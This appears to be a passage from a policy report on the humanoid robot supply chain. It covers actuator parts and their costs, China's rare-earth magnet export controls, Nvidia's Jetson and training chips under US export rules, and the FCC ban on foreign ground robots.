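A small motor spins fast but with little torque, so a rotary actuator needs a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for torque. Many humanoids use a harmonic reducer, in which the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug stretches the cup so that the cup's teeth meet those of a rigid outer ring only at the two ends of the oval. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the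 joint. A motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute then turns the joint at 30, with about 100 times the torque, less friction. The cup flexes 6,000 times a minute at that speed, which is one reason few companies can make a reducer that lasts.

A linear actuator uses a screw instead. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers sit between a central shaft and a nut and circle the shaft like planets. If the thread advances 5 mm per turn and friction takes a fifth of the work, a motor producing 2 newton-metres of torque pushes with about 2,000 newtons, enough to lift 200 kg. A ball screw does the same job with steel balls, but a roller screw of the same size can carry more because its rollers share the load over many more points of contact.

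Bearings keep the moving parts in line and carry the robot's weight. An encoder measures the joint's angle. A six-axis force sensor, usually at the wrist or ankle, measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes, which helps the software detect problems such as a jammed plug. According to McKinsey, the controller must coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often a thousand or more times a second.

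Walking is hard on actuators because each footstep sends a shock back up through the gears. Firgelli's *Humanoid Robot Actuators*, a guide by a company that sells actuators, warns that if the screw cannot turn backwards under load, the gearbox takes the whole shock and can shear. The actuators' weight is also a problem because the robot must lift them with every step. On Firgelli's measure of energy used per unit of weight and distance, two-legged robots typically score 0.2 to 0.5, and wheeled vehicles 0.01 to 0.05.

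### What the joints cost

A humanoid has between 28 and 44 actuators, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). The higher totals include more of the small actuators in the hands. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

McKinsey's estimate that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the bill of materials is near the middle of the published range. The research firm Interact Analysis, in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025), estimates more than 30% for advanced robots and more than 50% for some basic ones, because advanced robots also have expensive hands, chips and sensors. The German parts maker Schaeffler estimates about 50%, according to Machine Design's *Integrated Actuation is Key to Affordable Humanoids*, and the Korean parts maker Hyundai Mobis estimates more than 60%. Schaeffler and Hyundai Mobis both sell actuators, which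 may bias their estimates.

The gearbox accounts for 30 to 50% of an actuator's cost, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. Combined with McKinsey's range, that makes gearboxes 12 to 30% of the robot's total parts cost.

McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. At the low end, actuators would cost $12,000 to $18,000, or 40 to 60 percent of the total. Ignoring the hands, that is $400 to $600 for each of 30 joints. The industry's long-term target is a total below $20,000. If the actuators' share stayed the same, each joint would then have to cost less than about $270 to $400.

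### Who makes the parts

The capacity shares in the table come from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. The information on reducers and China's imports comes from The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter essay on robot supply chains, and the information on ball screws comes from MERICS.

| Part | Leading makers outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive of Japan, about 85% of the world market | Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market has roughly tripled since 2018 |
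| Planetary roller screws | SKF of Sweden and a few Asian firms | Xinjian reportedly supplies Tesla |
| Ball screws | Schaeffler of Germany, THK and NSK of Japan | Imports about 90% |
| Precision bearings | Japan 25% of capacity, Germany 20% | 40% of capacity |
| Encoders and position sensors | Japan 30%, Germany 15% | 40% |
| Drive circuits | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | 30% |
| Six-axis force sensors | ATI of the United States, OnRobot of Denmark | No share published |
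| Motor magnets | Japan 3%, United States 3% | 90% |

The import figure comes from a US congressional commission, which reported in November 2025 that China also bought about 70% of its precision actuators abroad. By its count, Chinese suppliers provided about 30% of the components in China's robots, against an official target of 70%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Unitree making more than 90% of its core components itself. The most likely explanation is that the commission counted all types of robots, most of them industrial arms, which need more precise parts than small humanoids do.

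Harmonic reducers could become scarce as humanoid production grows. Harmonic Drive's Ariake plant in Japan could make 220,000 a month in 2022, or 2.6 million a year. If half of a robot's 28 joints use one, 100,000 humanoids need 1.4 million and a million humanoids need 14 million, more than five such plants could make in a year. McKinsey expects suppliers to struggle to keep up, because each new line needs special tools and customers take a long time to approve its output.

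Designers can avoid harmonic reducers, at some cost in size or precision. Humanoid.guide lists five types of transmission. Schaeffler's rotary actuator uses planetary gears, in which small gears circle a central one. McKinsey thinks cycloidal drives, which use a wobbling disc, are easier to make in volume. A shortage of harmonic reducers would therefore hurt some robot makers much more than others.

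American and European robot makers have chosen very different suppliers:

- **Tesla** reportedly buys linear actuators from Sanhua, rotary joints from Tuopu and reducers from Leaderdrive, all Chinese. The Body Problem notes that Tesla has not confirmed a widely reported $685 million order from Sanhua. Zafar (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*, relays a Taiwanese report that Tesla is also working with suppliers in Taiwan on reducers and joint modules.
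- **Figure AI**, a Californian start-up, designs its own actuators. Its factory can make 12,000 robots a year, and the company plans to make 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years.
- **Boston Dynamics** is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, which belongs to the same Korean group.
- **Humanoid**, a London start-up, has made Schaeffler its preferred supplier for more than half of its joint actuators until 2031. The agreement covers at least a million units.

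Tesla's choice of Chinese suppliers is the most revealing, because it has set some of the highest production targets and could have bought from Japan or Germany. The Body Problem attributes the decision to cost and speed. If that is right, Tesla depends on China for actuators because of a price gap that investment elsewhere could close. Sanhua and Tuopu in turn buy many precision parts from Japan and Europe.

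In February 2026, Thailand approved plans by five of Tesla's Chinese suppliers to build robot-parts factories there. Skydio lost its battery supply because its Japanese-owned supplier had a factory in China. The Thai factories would instead be outside China but Chinese-owned, so Beijing could still put pressure on their parent companies.

### The machines that grind the parts

The teeth of a reducer and the threads of a roller screw must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, so manufacturers finish them on grinding machines. A country that wants to make its own screws must first build or buy the grinders.

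Analysts disagree about how exposed the United States is. *The Body Problem* finds little cause for alarm, because American factories made about $1.1 billion of grinding machines in 2024 and imports were only about $140 million, mostly from allies. Michelle Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026) finds no American company confirmed to make precision grinders, or grinders for very small gears, in volume.

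Sun's evidence is more directly relevant to robots. The total value of American grinder production does not show whether any of those machines can finish a robot's gears, and about 99% of the grinders the country imports are simple sharpening machines. Sun puts grinder imports at $440 million in 2025, three times The Body Problem's figure for 2024, so the two probably count different machines. Sun also reports that imports rose 29.5% for grinders and 76.7% for gear-making machines in the first nine months of 2026. Robot makers have to compete for machine tools with makers of aircraft, turbines and munitions, which account for much of the demand.

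China has a similar weakness in computer-controlled machine tools. Beijing had wanted Chinese firms to hold 80% of the domestic market, but Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany hold 69%. A Japanese and German embargo would slow the expansion of Chinese screw production without stopping it, because existing machines would go on working for years with spare parts. Withholding magnets works faster, because every new motor needs a set.

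On 28 October 2026 the White House declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security and began 180 days of negotiations with trading partners. It has set no tariffs yet, but a tariff on German and Japanese grinders would raise costs for any American company trying to make its own screws.

### What the 63% figure counts

Many accounts of Chinese dominance cite a figure of 63%. MERICS writes that China "controls 63 percent of the key companies" in the supply chain for humanoid components. CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* turns this into a share of the whole supply chain, and The Next Web calls it 63% of the hardware chain.

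All of them trace back to Morgan Stanley's *The Humanoid 100*, a February 2025 report for investors. It lists 100 publicly traded companies linked to humanoids and sorts them into makers of the robot's "brain", makers of its "body" and firms that build whole robots. The bank could confirm involvement in humanoids for only 52% of them, while the rest had the potential to be involved.

The 63% is therefore a share of companies, not of output, sales or the value of parts. Large and small companies each count once, and companies without traded shares do not count.

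The 63% figure is probably the Chinese share of a smaller group, such as parts makers that Morgan Stanley had confirmed were working on humanoids. It cannot be a share of the whole list, because Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* (2025) counts 37 Chinese companies among the 100. It cannot be a share of the 64 "body" companies either, because 63% of 64 is 40, more than the total number of Chinese companies on the list.

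In the same report, 56% of companies involved in humanoids were Chinese, as were 45% of the firms that build whole robots. CIW applies the 45% to body parts instead. Chelsea Sun (2026), writing for TMTPost, cites a later Morgan Stanley list of 100 companies, focused on hardware, of which 56 are Chinese. China's shares of individual parts, which range from 30% of drive circuits to 90% of magnets, are a better guide to who depends on whom.

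### From ore to motor

The strong magnets in robot motors are about 30% rare earths by weight, mainly neodymium and praseodymium. The rest is mostly iron, with a little boron.

| Stage | What happens | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Companies dig up the ore and concentrate it | About 69% |
| Refining | Plants separate the rare earths, which are chemically very alike, and turn them into metal | About 90%, together with magnet processing |
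| Magnet making | Factories melt the metals into an alloy, grind it to powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it and cut it to shape | About 90% of capacity for motor magnets |

Opening a mine elsewhere does little unless a refinery outside China can take the ore.

Widely quoted estimates put the magnets in one humanoid at roughly 2 to 4 kg. A higher figure, up to 4.5 kg, comes from a weak source, *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026), which reposts an article from the energy site Oilprice. A summary of a similar article, China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026), gives about 30 motors per robot and promotes the rare-earth company REalloys, which benefits from alarm about magnets. Together the two figures imply about 150 grams per motor, at least ten times the amount in a small drone's motor.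 That is plausible for a hip but probably too high for a wrist, so 4.5 kg is best treated as a maximum.

Even at that maximum, 100,000 humanoids would need only 450 tonnes of magnets. The world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year, mostly for cars, wind turbines, appliances and electronics. Robot makers buy too little to affect the price or to be any supplier's priority in a shortage.

Most of the supply problem comes from dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths that are scarcer than neodymium. A neodymium magnet loses its resistance to demagnetisation as it heats up, and ordinary grades are rated only to about 80°C. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium lets a magnet work at 150°C or more. A robot's motors can get hot even when it is barely moving. When a humanoid holds a box at arm's length, its shoulder motor produces torque without turning, so all the electricity it uses becomes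 heat.

### What China controls

China has two sets of export rules on rare earths, and press reports often confuse them. The older and narrower set remains in force.

| | April 2025 rules | October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Who needs a licence | Exporters in China | Also companies abroad that ship certain goods containing Chinese rare earths |
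| Neodymium magnets covered | Those containing dysprosium or terbium | The same magnets, and parts and modules that contain them |
| Military buyers | Need a licence like other buyers, under this announcement | Refused in principle |

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. CIRS Group's *China Imposes Export Controls on Certain Medium-to-Heavy Rare-Earth-Related Items* gives the full text. The rules cover metals, alloys, oxides and some magnets. Exporters must state on the customs form whether their goods are on the list, and customs officers hold doubtful shipments while they investigate. Ordinary neodymium magnets without heavy rare earths need no licence. A separate ban on selling any dual-use item to American military users was still in effect in late 2025, according to the law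 firm Pillsbury.

On 9 October 2025 China issued six more announcements, covering additional rare-earth materials and equipment, rare-earth technology, lithium batteries, graphite for battery anodes and superhard materials. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) matters most for robots. Under it, a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to ship foreign-made magnets, or parts containing them, from one country outside China to another if the listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The rule also covers magnets that foreign firms make with Chinese technology.

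A robot joint could easily reach the 0.1% threshold. For a $500 actuator, 0.1% is 50 cents, the value of about 1.7 grams of dysprosium at an assumed price of $300 a kilogram. A 150-gram magnet with an assumed dysprosium content of 3% would contain 4.5 grams. On these assumptions, a German actuator with Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would need a Chinese licence to be shipped to a robot factory in Texas.

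On 7 November 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year. In exchange, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025), the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

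Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 without settling the matter. After their May meeting, Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that the wording of a White House factsheet suggested China would keep its licensing system. Their September meeting made no headway on mineral restrictions, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. The November summit in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the pause runs out, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

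### What the licences did to Optimus

Less than three weeks after the April rules took effect, Elon Musk said they had affected Optimus production. Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), a Russian summary of a Reuters report, says China wanted an assurance that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes, and that Tesla was applying for a licence. Approvals could take a few weeks to several months.

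Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and missed the target. Chelsea Sun reports that Tesla and two other American makers, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, each shipped only about 150 to 500 robots that year. The magnet rules may have contributed to Tesla's shortfall, but the public record does not show how much. Tesla's design was also still changing, and in October Musk blamed a wider problem, calling the supply chain for humanoids "non-existent".

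The case does show that a licence requirement can give China leverage even when no application is refused. A delay of a few months does little harm to a company with a stable product and a large stock of parts. It does much more harm to a company whose engineers revise the motors every few months and need new magnets for each version. Chinese officials also learn from the application what the buyer is making.

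### How much leverage the magnets give

A robot maker can cheaply stockpile enough magnets to cover a short supply interruption. At 4.5 kg of magnets per robot, 5,000 robots need 22.5 tonnes, or about three cubic metres. But factories cut magnets to fit a particular motor, so a redesign could make the stock useless. Chinese officials can also turn down an unusually large order.

Designers can try to use little or no dysprosium and terbium. In 2016 Honda and the Japanese steelmaker Daido announced a hybrid-car motor with neodymium magnets free of heavy rare earths, whose finer crystal grains resist heat better. Manufacturers can also apply dysprosium only to the edges of the grains, which uses much less of it. Better cooling or a higher gear ratio keeps the motor cooler. Sanderson does not believe there is a shortage of neodymium outside China, so a maker that took these steps could probably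 keep its factory running under the April rules. Replacing rare-earth magnets altogether is much harder for a machine that walks, because ferrite magnets, the cheap kind used on refrigerator doors, are far weaker and would require much heavier motors.

In July 2025 MP Materials, the American company with the Pentagon's guaranteed minimum price, said it would begin commissioning a second magnet factory in 2028 and raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. At 4.5 kg per robot, that is enough for 2.2 million humanoids. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, which would need 5,400 tonnes. But carmakers, weapons makers and electronics companies want the same magnets, and Apple has already agreed to buy some of them. Defence needs will probably come first, because the government has promised to buy the new factory's output.

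Supplies of dysprosium and terbium are less certain. REalloys has rights to part of the output of a Canadian refinery and makes metals and magnet materials in Ohio, but China Money Network gives no tonnage. Europe is further behind. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act aims, by 2030, to have no single outside country supply more than 65% of the bloc's consumption of any strategic raw material, but the bloc has almost no refining capacity. The Next Web notes that an actuator Schaeffler assembles in Germany still contains a magnet refined in China.

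China's hold on magnets is therefore strongest now and should weaken from about 2028, if the new plants open on time. Using it also hurts Chinese firms, because each delay gives foreign buyers another reason to sign long contracts with their rivals. The April rules do less of this harm because they list magnets but not finished motors or joints. A foreign company that cannot get a magnet licence may be able to buy the complete actuator from Sanhua or Tuopu instead, which would bring more of the work to China.

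If the October rules return on 10 January, a Thai factory would need Beijing's permission to ship a joint containing Chinese magnets to Texas. Moving assembly out of China would then no longer avoid Chinese export controls.

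## Chips and robot software

Many Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia for the processors inside their robots and much of the software used to train them, just as American makers depend on Chinese magnets. Training a robot's AI model and running it on the robot require different chips, and American export rules treat the two kinds of chip very differently.

### Training a model and running it

Data-centre chips train a model by running it on millions of examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting its billions of internal numbers slightly after each batch. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so fast memory and fast links between chips matter as much as raw speed. The finished model runs on the robot's edge chip, because a robot about to drop a box cannot wait for a reply from a distant server. The edge chip has to work quickly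 on battery power, but it does not need links to other chips.

Robot models have taken little computing power to train. Nvidia reported that the first version of GR00T, its open vision-language-action model for humanoids, took about 50,000 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip. Meta needed about 31 million such hours for its largest Llama 3.1 language model, some 600 times as many. A robot start-up with a hundred H100s could match the GR00T run in three weeks. This helps explain Caixin's finding that American chip curbs had so far done Chinese robot makers little direct harm, and that engineering, cost and reliability held them back more.

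That may change. The GR00T figure leaves out the computing that Nvidia used to generate artificial training videos. Developers in both countries are also working on world models, which predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. Training these models on large amounts of video takes far more computing.

### Jetson and Isaac

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in August 2025, is a palm-sized module with 128 GB of memory and a Blackwell-generation graphics processor, the same family as some of the company's most advanced data-centre chips. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the developer kit cost $3,499 and repeated Nvidia's claim that Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of the previous module, Orin. That figure makes the gain look larger because it compares 4-bit operations on Thor with 8-bit operations on Orin. At 8 bits on both, Thor is about 3.8 times as fast.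 Developers can often shrink a finished model to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, so they may still get much of the larger gain.

Nvidia designed Thor to run several AI models at once, such as one that interprets speech and another that moves the arms. According to MERICS, the first companies to receive it included UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot.

The Isaac tools come in before the robot does any work. Isaac Sim simulates a robot and its surroundings, including what its cameras would see. Isaac Lab lets a simulated robot learn by trial and error:

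1. The developer sets a reward, such as points for walking forward without falling.
2. One graphics chip simulates thousands of copies of the robot, each trying slightly different movements.
3. The software strengthens whatever earned the most points.
4. The developer varies friction, weight and lighting between copies, so that the real world looks like one more variation.

With 4,000 copies running at normal speed, an hour of simulation gives more than five months of practice. Unitree does its simulated training in Isaac Lab, and Galbot produced its simulated grasps with Isaac Sim.

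These tools are free, but Isaac Sim needs Nvidia graphics chips, and code written for those chips moves easily to a Jetson. A company that starts with Nvidia's simulator has good reason to put an Nvidia chip in its robot.

Nvidia also needs robot bodies, and in June 2026 it announced a research robot that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with Jetson Thor, GR00T and hands from the Singaporean firm Sharpa, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). The robot's intended buyers include Stanford University. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia to Work with US, European Humanoid Robot Makers* reports that Nvidia plans similar projects with American, European and South Korean firms.

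### How American controls treat each chip

The main American test for AI chips uses a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The Commerce Department simplified the test in October 2023 with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more. Some data-centre chips with lower scores, down to 1,600, also need one if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres need a licence under this part of the rules only if they score 4,800 or more. The score excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in a calculation, which makers often include in their advertised figures.

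| Nvidia chip | Operations per second, without skipping zeros | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H100, for data centres | 989 trillion at 16 bits | about 15,800 |
| Jetson Thor | about 1,035 trillion at 4 bits | about 4,100 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | about 138 trillion at 8 bits | about 1,100 |

Thor is therefore about 14% below the threshold. A successor a sixth faster would cross it, so edge chips could soon come under the controls without any change in the law. Regulators have had another reason not to restrict these chips, which is that they are poorly suited to training large models. MERICS notes that Jetson modules have low memory bandwidth and cannot connect to other chips. Thor's memory bandwidth is about 273 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

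A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on data-centre chips by renting them abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

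The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significant". A start-up that rents a hundred chips for three weeks may fall below the threshold, while a carmaker training driving and robot models together is more likely to exceed it. The rule does not apply to Jetson modules already installed in robots.

### Whether to control edge chips

American officials are considering limits on Jetson exports but have not decided which models, if any, to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). The article names no officials, so the plan may be less advanced than the article suggests.

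Supporters of tighter controls can point out that sales of Jetson Thor to China are inconsistent with US policy. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls computing China's "principal chokepoint" in AI and notes that the Trump administration's stated policy keeps Blackwell chips out of China. Yet Chinese robot makers have been buying Jetson Thor, which contains a Blackwell processor, since 2025. One buyer, Unitree, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to a June report in the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to China's government. The report also said that analysts expected tighter controls on Unitree's work with Nvidia.

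There is also a case for imposing controls early, because they would hurt Chinese makers most while their robots still depend on Nvidia's software. Moving a robot off Jetson means revising its software, adapting its models and retesting everything, and Chinese chips may be slower.

Opponents think the same controls would end that dependence. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own, and that the United States should aim to be the world's preferred supplier of edge devices as well as data-centre chips. Triolo objects in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a few sensitive technologies have already spread across much of the chip industry. Restricting edge chips, which are also used in farm machines and surgical equipment, would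 extend the controls further.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects on more practical grounds, predicting that buyers will get round any single point of control and noting that small models built for particular jobs are becoming more valuable. Robot models are small and run on chips that several Chinese companies can design.

Both sides agree that Chinese makers would look for substitutes. The main question is whether those substitutes are already good enough for the robots customers want.

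### Chinese chips

| Edge chip | Designer | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Main use in robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | Nvidia | about 520, or 1,035 skipping zeros | Advanced humanoids |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Nvidia | about 140, or 275 skipping zeros | Earlier humanoids and research robots |
| Three Turing chips | XPeng | 2,250 | XPeng's own IRON |
| RDK S600 | D-Robotics | 560 | Aimed at humanoids, planned for 2026 |
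| RDK S100 | D-Robotics | 80 | Development kits, smaller robots |
| Atlas 200I A2 | Huawei | 20 | Mostly cameras and industrial machines |
| RK3588 | Rockchip | 6 | Basic control computers |

The Chinese figures come from the companies, which do not always explain how they count. Published speeds also make rivals look closer to Nvidia than they are, because developers have to make a particular model run well on a particular chip, and Nvidia's software makes that easier.

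D-Robotics is the robotics arm of Horizon Robotics, which makes driving chips for Chinese carmakers. Most of D-Robotics' chips have gone into simpler machines such as robot vacuums and lawnmowers. If its S600 chip performs as advertised, it would be about as fast as Nvidia's Thor on 8-bit calculations when neither chip skips zeros. XPeng uses its own chips in both its cars and its robot, but a start-up without a car business could hardly afford to develop such a chip.

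Many cheap robots don't need a chip as powerful as Thor. The Spanish security firm Alias Robotics examined a Unitree G1 in 2025 and found a Rockchip RK3588 processor inside. Unitree adds a Jetson Orin to the version it sells to developers. Thor is also too expensive for the makers of the cheapest humanoids. Nvidia priced it at $2,999 per module in orders of 1,000, or about 20,500 yuan, which is more than half the starting price of Unitree's R1.

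Chinese-designed chips may still depend on foreign factories. Rockchip's RK3588 uses an 8-nanometre process, and TSMC of Taiwan has made Horizon's car chips. Under an earlier American rule, foundries must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. The new rule could therefore hinder Chinese makers of edge chips, even though it does not affect Jetson.

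Chinese foundries could probably take over production, since robots need few chips. If each robot used one 400-square-millimetre chip and half the chips on each wafer worked, 100,000 robots would need about 1,400 wafers. Outside estimates put monthly output on the most advanced lines of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at well over ten times that. Redesigning the chip for another foundry would be the slow part, since it commonly takes a year or more.

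Huawei matters more as a source of training chips. On paper, its Ascend 910C does about four-fifths as many 16-bit operations a second as an Nvidia H100. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, lists lower memory bandwidth, weaker links between chips and immature software among the Ascend line's faults (FDD (2025)). Weak links matter less for a robot model that trains on a hundred chips than for a chatbot that needs tens of thousands. The software may be the larger obstacle, because most robotics code is written for Nvidia hardware.

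### Simulators and open models

China's own simulators do little to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. AgiBot's Genie Sim and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's GRUtopia both run on Nvidia's Isaac Sim. The easiest fallback is MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator from Google DeepMind that runs on ordinary processors. Unitree already publishes MuJoCo code for its robots. MuJoCo is American-owned, but nobody can withdraw copies that developers already have. The same is true of the published versions of Isaac Lab and GR00T. Washington could keep future versions from Chinese firms only if Nvidia stopped publishing them.

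MERICS credits Google DeepMind with starting the field of vision-language-action models and finds that Chinese teams are making progress on particular tasks but lack general models. Galbot, for example, has separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. Chinese teams can build on American open models such as OpenVLA, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, and π0, from the Californian start-up Physical Intelligence. Nvidia, in turn, built its Cosmos Reason model, which helps robots reason about physical scenes, on a model from China's Alibaba.

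### Chinese and American models on the same robots

Robot models are hard to compare because most companies test their own model on their own robot. RoboChallenge, which began in October 2025, runs different models on the same physical robots. Every model attempts each of 30 tabletop tasks ten times. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, took first place by succeeding in about 50% of attempts, compared with about 43% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

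The gap is only 23 attempts out of 300, which chance alone could almost explain. Spirit AI's model was also several months newer, and the comparison left out the strongest closed American models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure AI's Helix. One of the organisers, Dexmal, is itself a Chinese robotics company, founded by Tang Wenbin, who complained that the robots' IQ was too low.

The result is good evidence that Chinese companies can match the best American models that anyone can download. It does not show how they compare with the models American companies do not release. A success rate of about 50% on tabletop tasks is also far below what factories require.

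### How tight the chip chokepoint is

| | Edge chips | Training chips | Magnets with dysprosium or terbium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could withhold them | United States | United States | China |
| Licence needed in December 2026 | Not for current Jetson modules under the performance test | Yes, for advanced chips | Yes |
| Main obstacle to replacing them | Rewriting and retesting software | Chip production and software | Refineries and magnet factories |
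| Likely time to replace them | One to three years for advanced robots, less for simple ones | Several years at the frontier, less for small robot models | From about 2028, sooner with redesigned motors |

The replacement times for chips are rough judgements, since no large Chinese humanoid maker has had to stop using Nvidia chips at short notice. If one did, it could keep selling simple robots with Rockchip processors while moving its advanced models to chips from D-Robotics or another supplier. An American maker that lost its magnet supply would have to redesign its motors before it could build any robots.

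Smuggling would also weaken a ban on edge chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. Those were mostly for data centres. Robot modules are palm-sized and would be easier to hide, and 100,000 robots with one module each would need a number within that range. Modules would also be easier to divert than magnets, which factories cut to fit particular motors. Still, a listed company such as Unitree could hardly build a product line on smuggled modules, because any customer could find them by opening the robot.

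Nvidia earns little from these robots today. If all 100,000 humanoids that Beijing forecasts for 2026 carried a Thor module, the sales would come to about $300 million, while Nvidia's annual revenue exceeds $200 billion. The company's interest is mainly in future sales, because developers who learn its tools now are likely to buy its chips for years. Nvidia therefore has a reason to oppose Washington's controls, whereas Beijing faces little such opposition from its magnet makers.

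Nvidia's influence may be weaker than it was. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Nvidia has created three senior compliance and security posts that report to Huang (Morales, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, has promised tighter controls if Blackwell chips have reached China (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks tighter controls have become more likely (EconoTimes, *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*, 2026).

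Beijing has moved first to control exports of robots themselves. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies will need licences to export advanced legged robots from 29 December 2026, and that the new controls also cover joints and AI tools. Depending on which joints the rules include, a foreign company that cannot get magnets may no longer be able to buy finished joints freely either. The controls on AI tools also suggest that Beijing thinks some Chinese robot software is worth keeping from rivals. The controls also hurt China's own exporters, and Unitree's shares dropped after the announcement.

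## Import bans, tariffs and rival subsidies outside China

On 28 July 2026, the United States stopped admitting new models of foreign-made ground robots when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added them to its Covered List, which already barred new foreign drones. China's licence rule for exporting advanced legged robots takes effect five months later. According to Reuters' *Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters* (2026), officials said they aimed to protect American AI infrastructure from security threats and bring fast-growing industries back to the country.

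### How the American ban works

New models on the Covered List cannot get the FCC authorisation they need to be sold, and every applicant must certify that its product is not on the list. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its finding on 27 July, and the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list the robots.

The ban applies to any "advanced robotic device". The full definition appears in a law firm's guide, White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*. A device must meet all of these conditions:

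- It moves on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

Practically every humanoid and quadruped on the market qualifies, since even Bluetooth is fast enough. An FCC official confirmed in Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* that robot vacuum cleaners do too. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* adds lawn mowers and delivery robots. FCC guidance from August suggests that automated vehicles that carry goods in warehouses may also count, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and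 Advanced Robotic Devices*.

The definition excludes road vehicles with network connections, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as powered wheelchairs, and fixed industrial robots. The exclusion of fixed robots matters most to factories, which can still import a Chinese arm that bolts to the floor but probably not the same arm on a self-driving base.

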